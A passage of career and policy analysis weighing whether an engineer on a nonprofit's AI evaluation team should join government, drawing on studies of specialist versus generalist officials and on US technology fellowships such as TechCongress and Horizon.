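This seems to contradict the study of business school graduates, in which focused bankers got smaller bonuses. But specialists were common among the bankers and may be scarcer in a service that expects its officers to be generalists. AI expertise is also scarce in most governments, so the Indian result may be the better guide for a technical person who joins one. However, that result is about promotion, and an officer can rise quickly without making better decisions.

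The Carnegie Endowment's *Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data* (2016), by Vaishnav and Khosla, found that Indian officers who joined at an older age in a large intake had limited prospects and did less to improve economic outcomes. It also found that exam scores and education strongly predicted early-career success. American fellowships avoid part of the problem of late entry by placing experienced people directly in more senior work.

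A government needs generalist officials who know how to get a testing requirement into a contract before the bids arrive, and specialists who can see that the test measures the wrong thing. The fellowships recruit specialists and teach them procedure, in three weeks of orientation at TechCongress or three months of part-time training at Horizon. Their organizers evidently think a technical person can learn enough procedure to start in weeks, while an administrator would need much longer to learn to judge a model evaluation. But a specialist probably also needs years to learn which office will object and what would satisfy it.

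For the engineer, this favours getting good at evaluations first. Two years on the nonprofit's testing team would give her published work to show a fellowship and skills to teach the office that takes her. If a congressional committee offered her a job on AI testing sooner, she should consider it seriously, since she would do direct work from the first week and would already be in government if a crisis came. A general administrative post in an agency with no role in AI would be a much weaker reason to leave the team.
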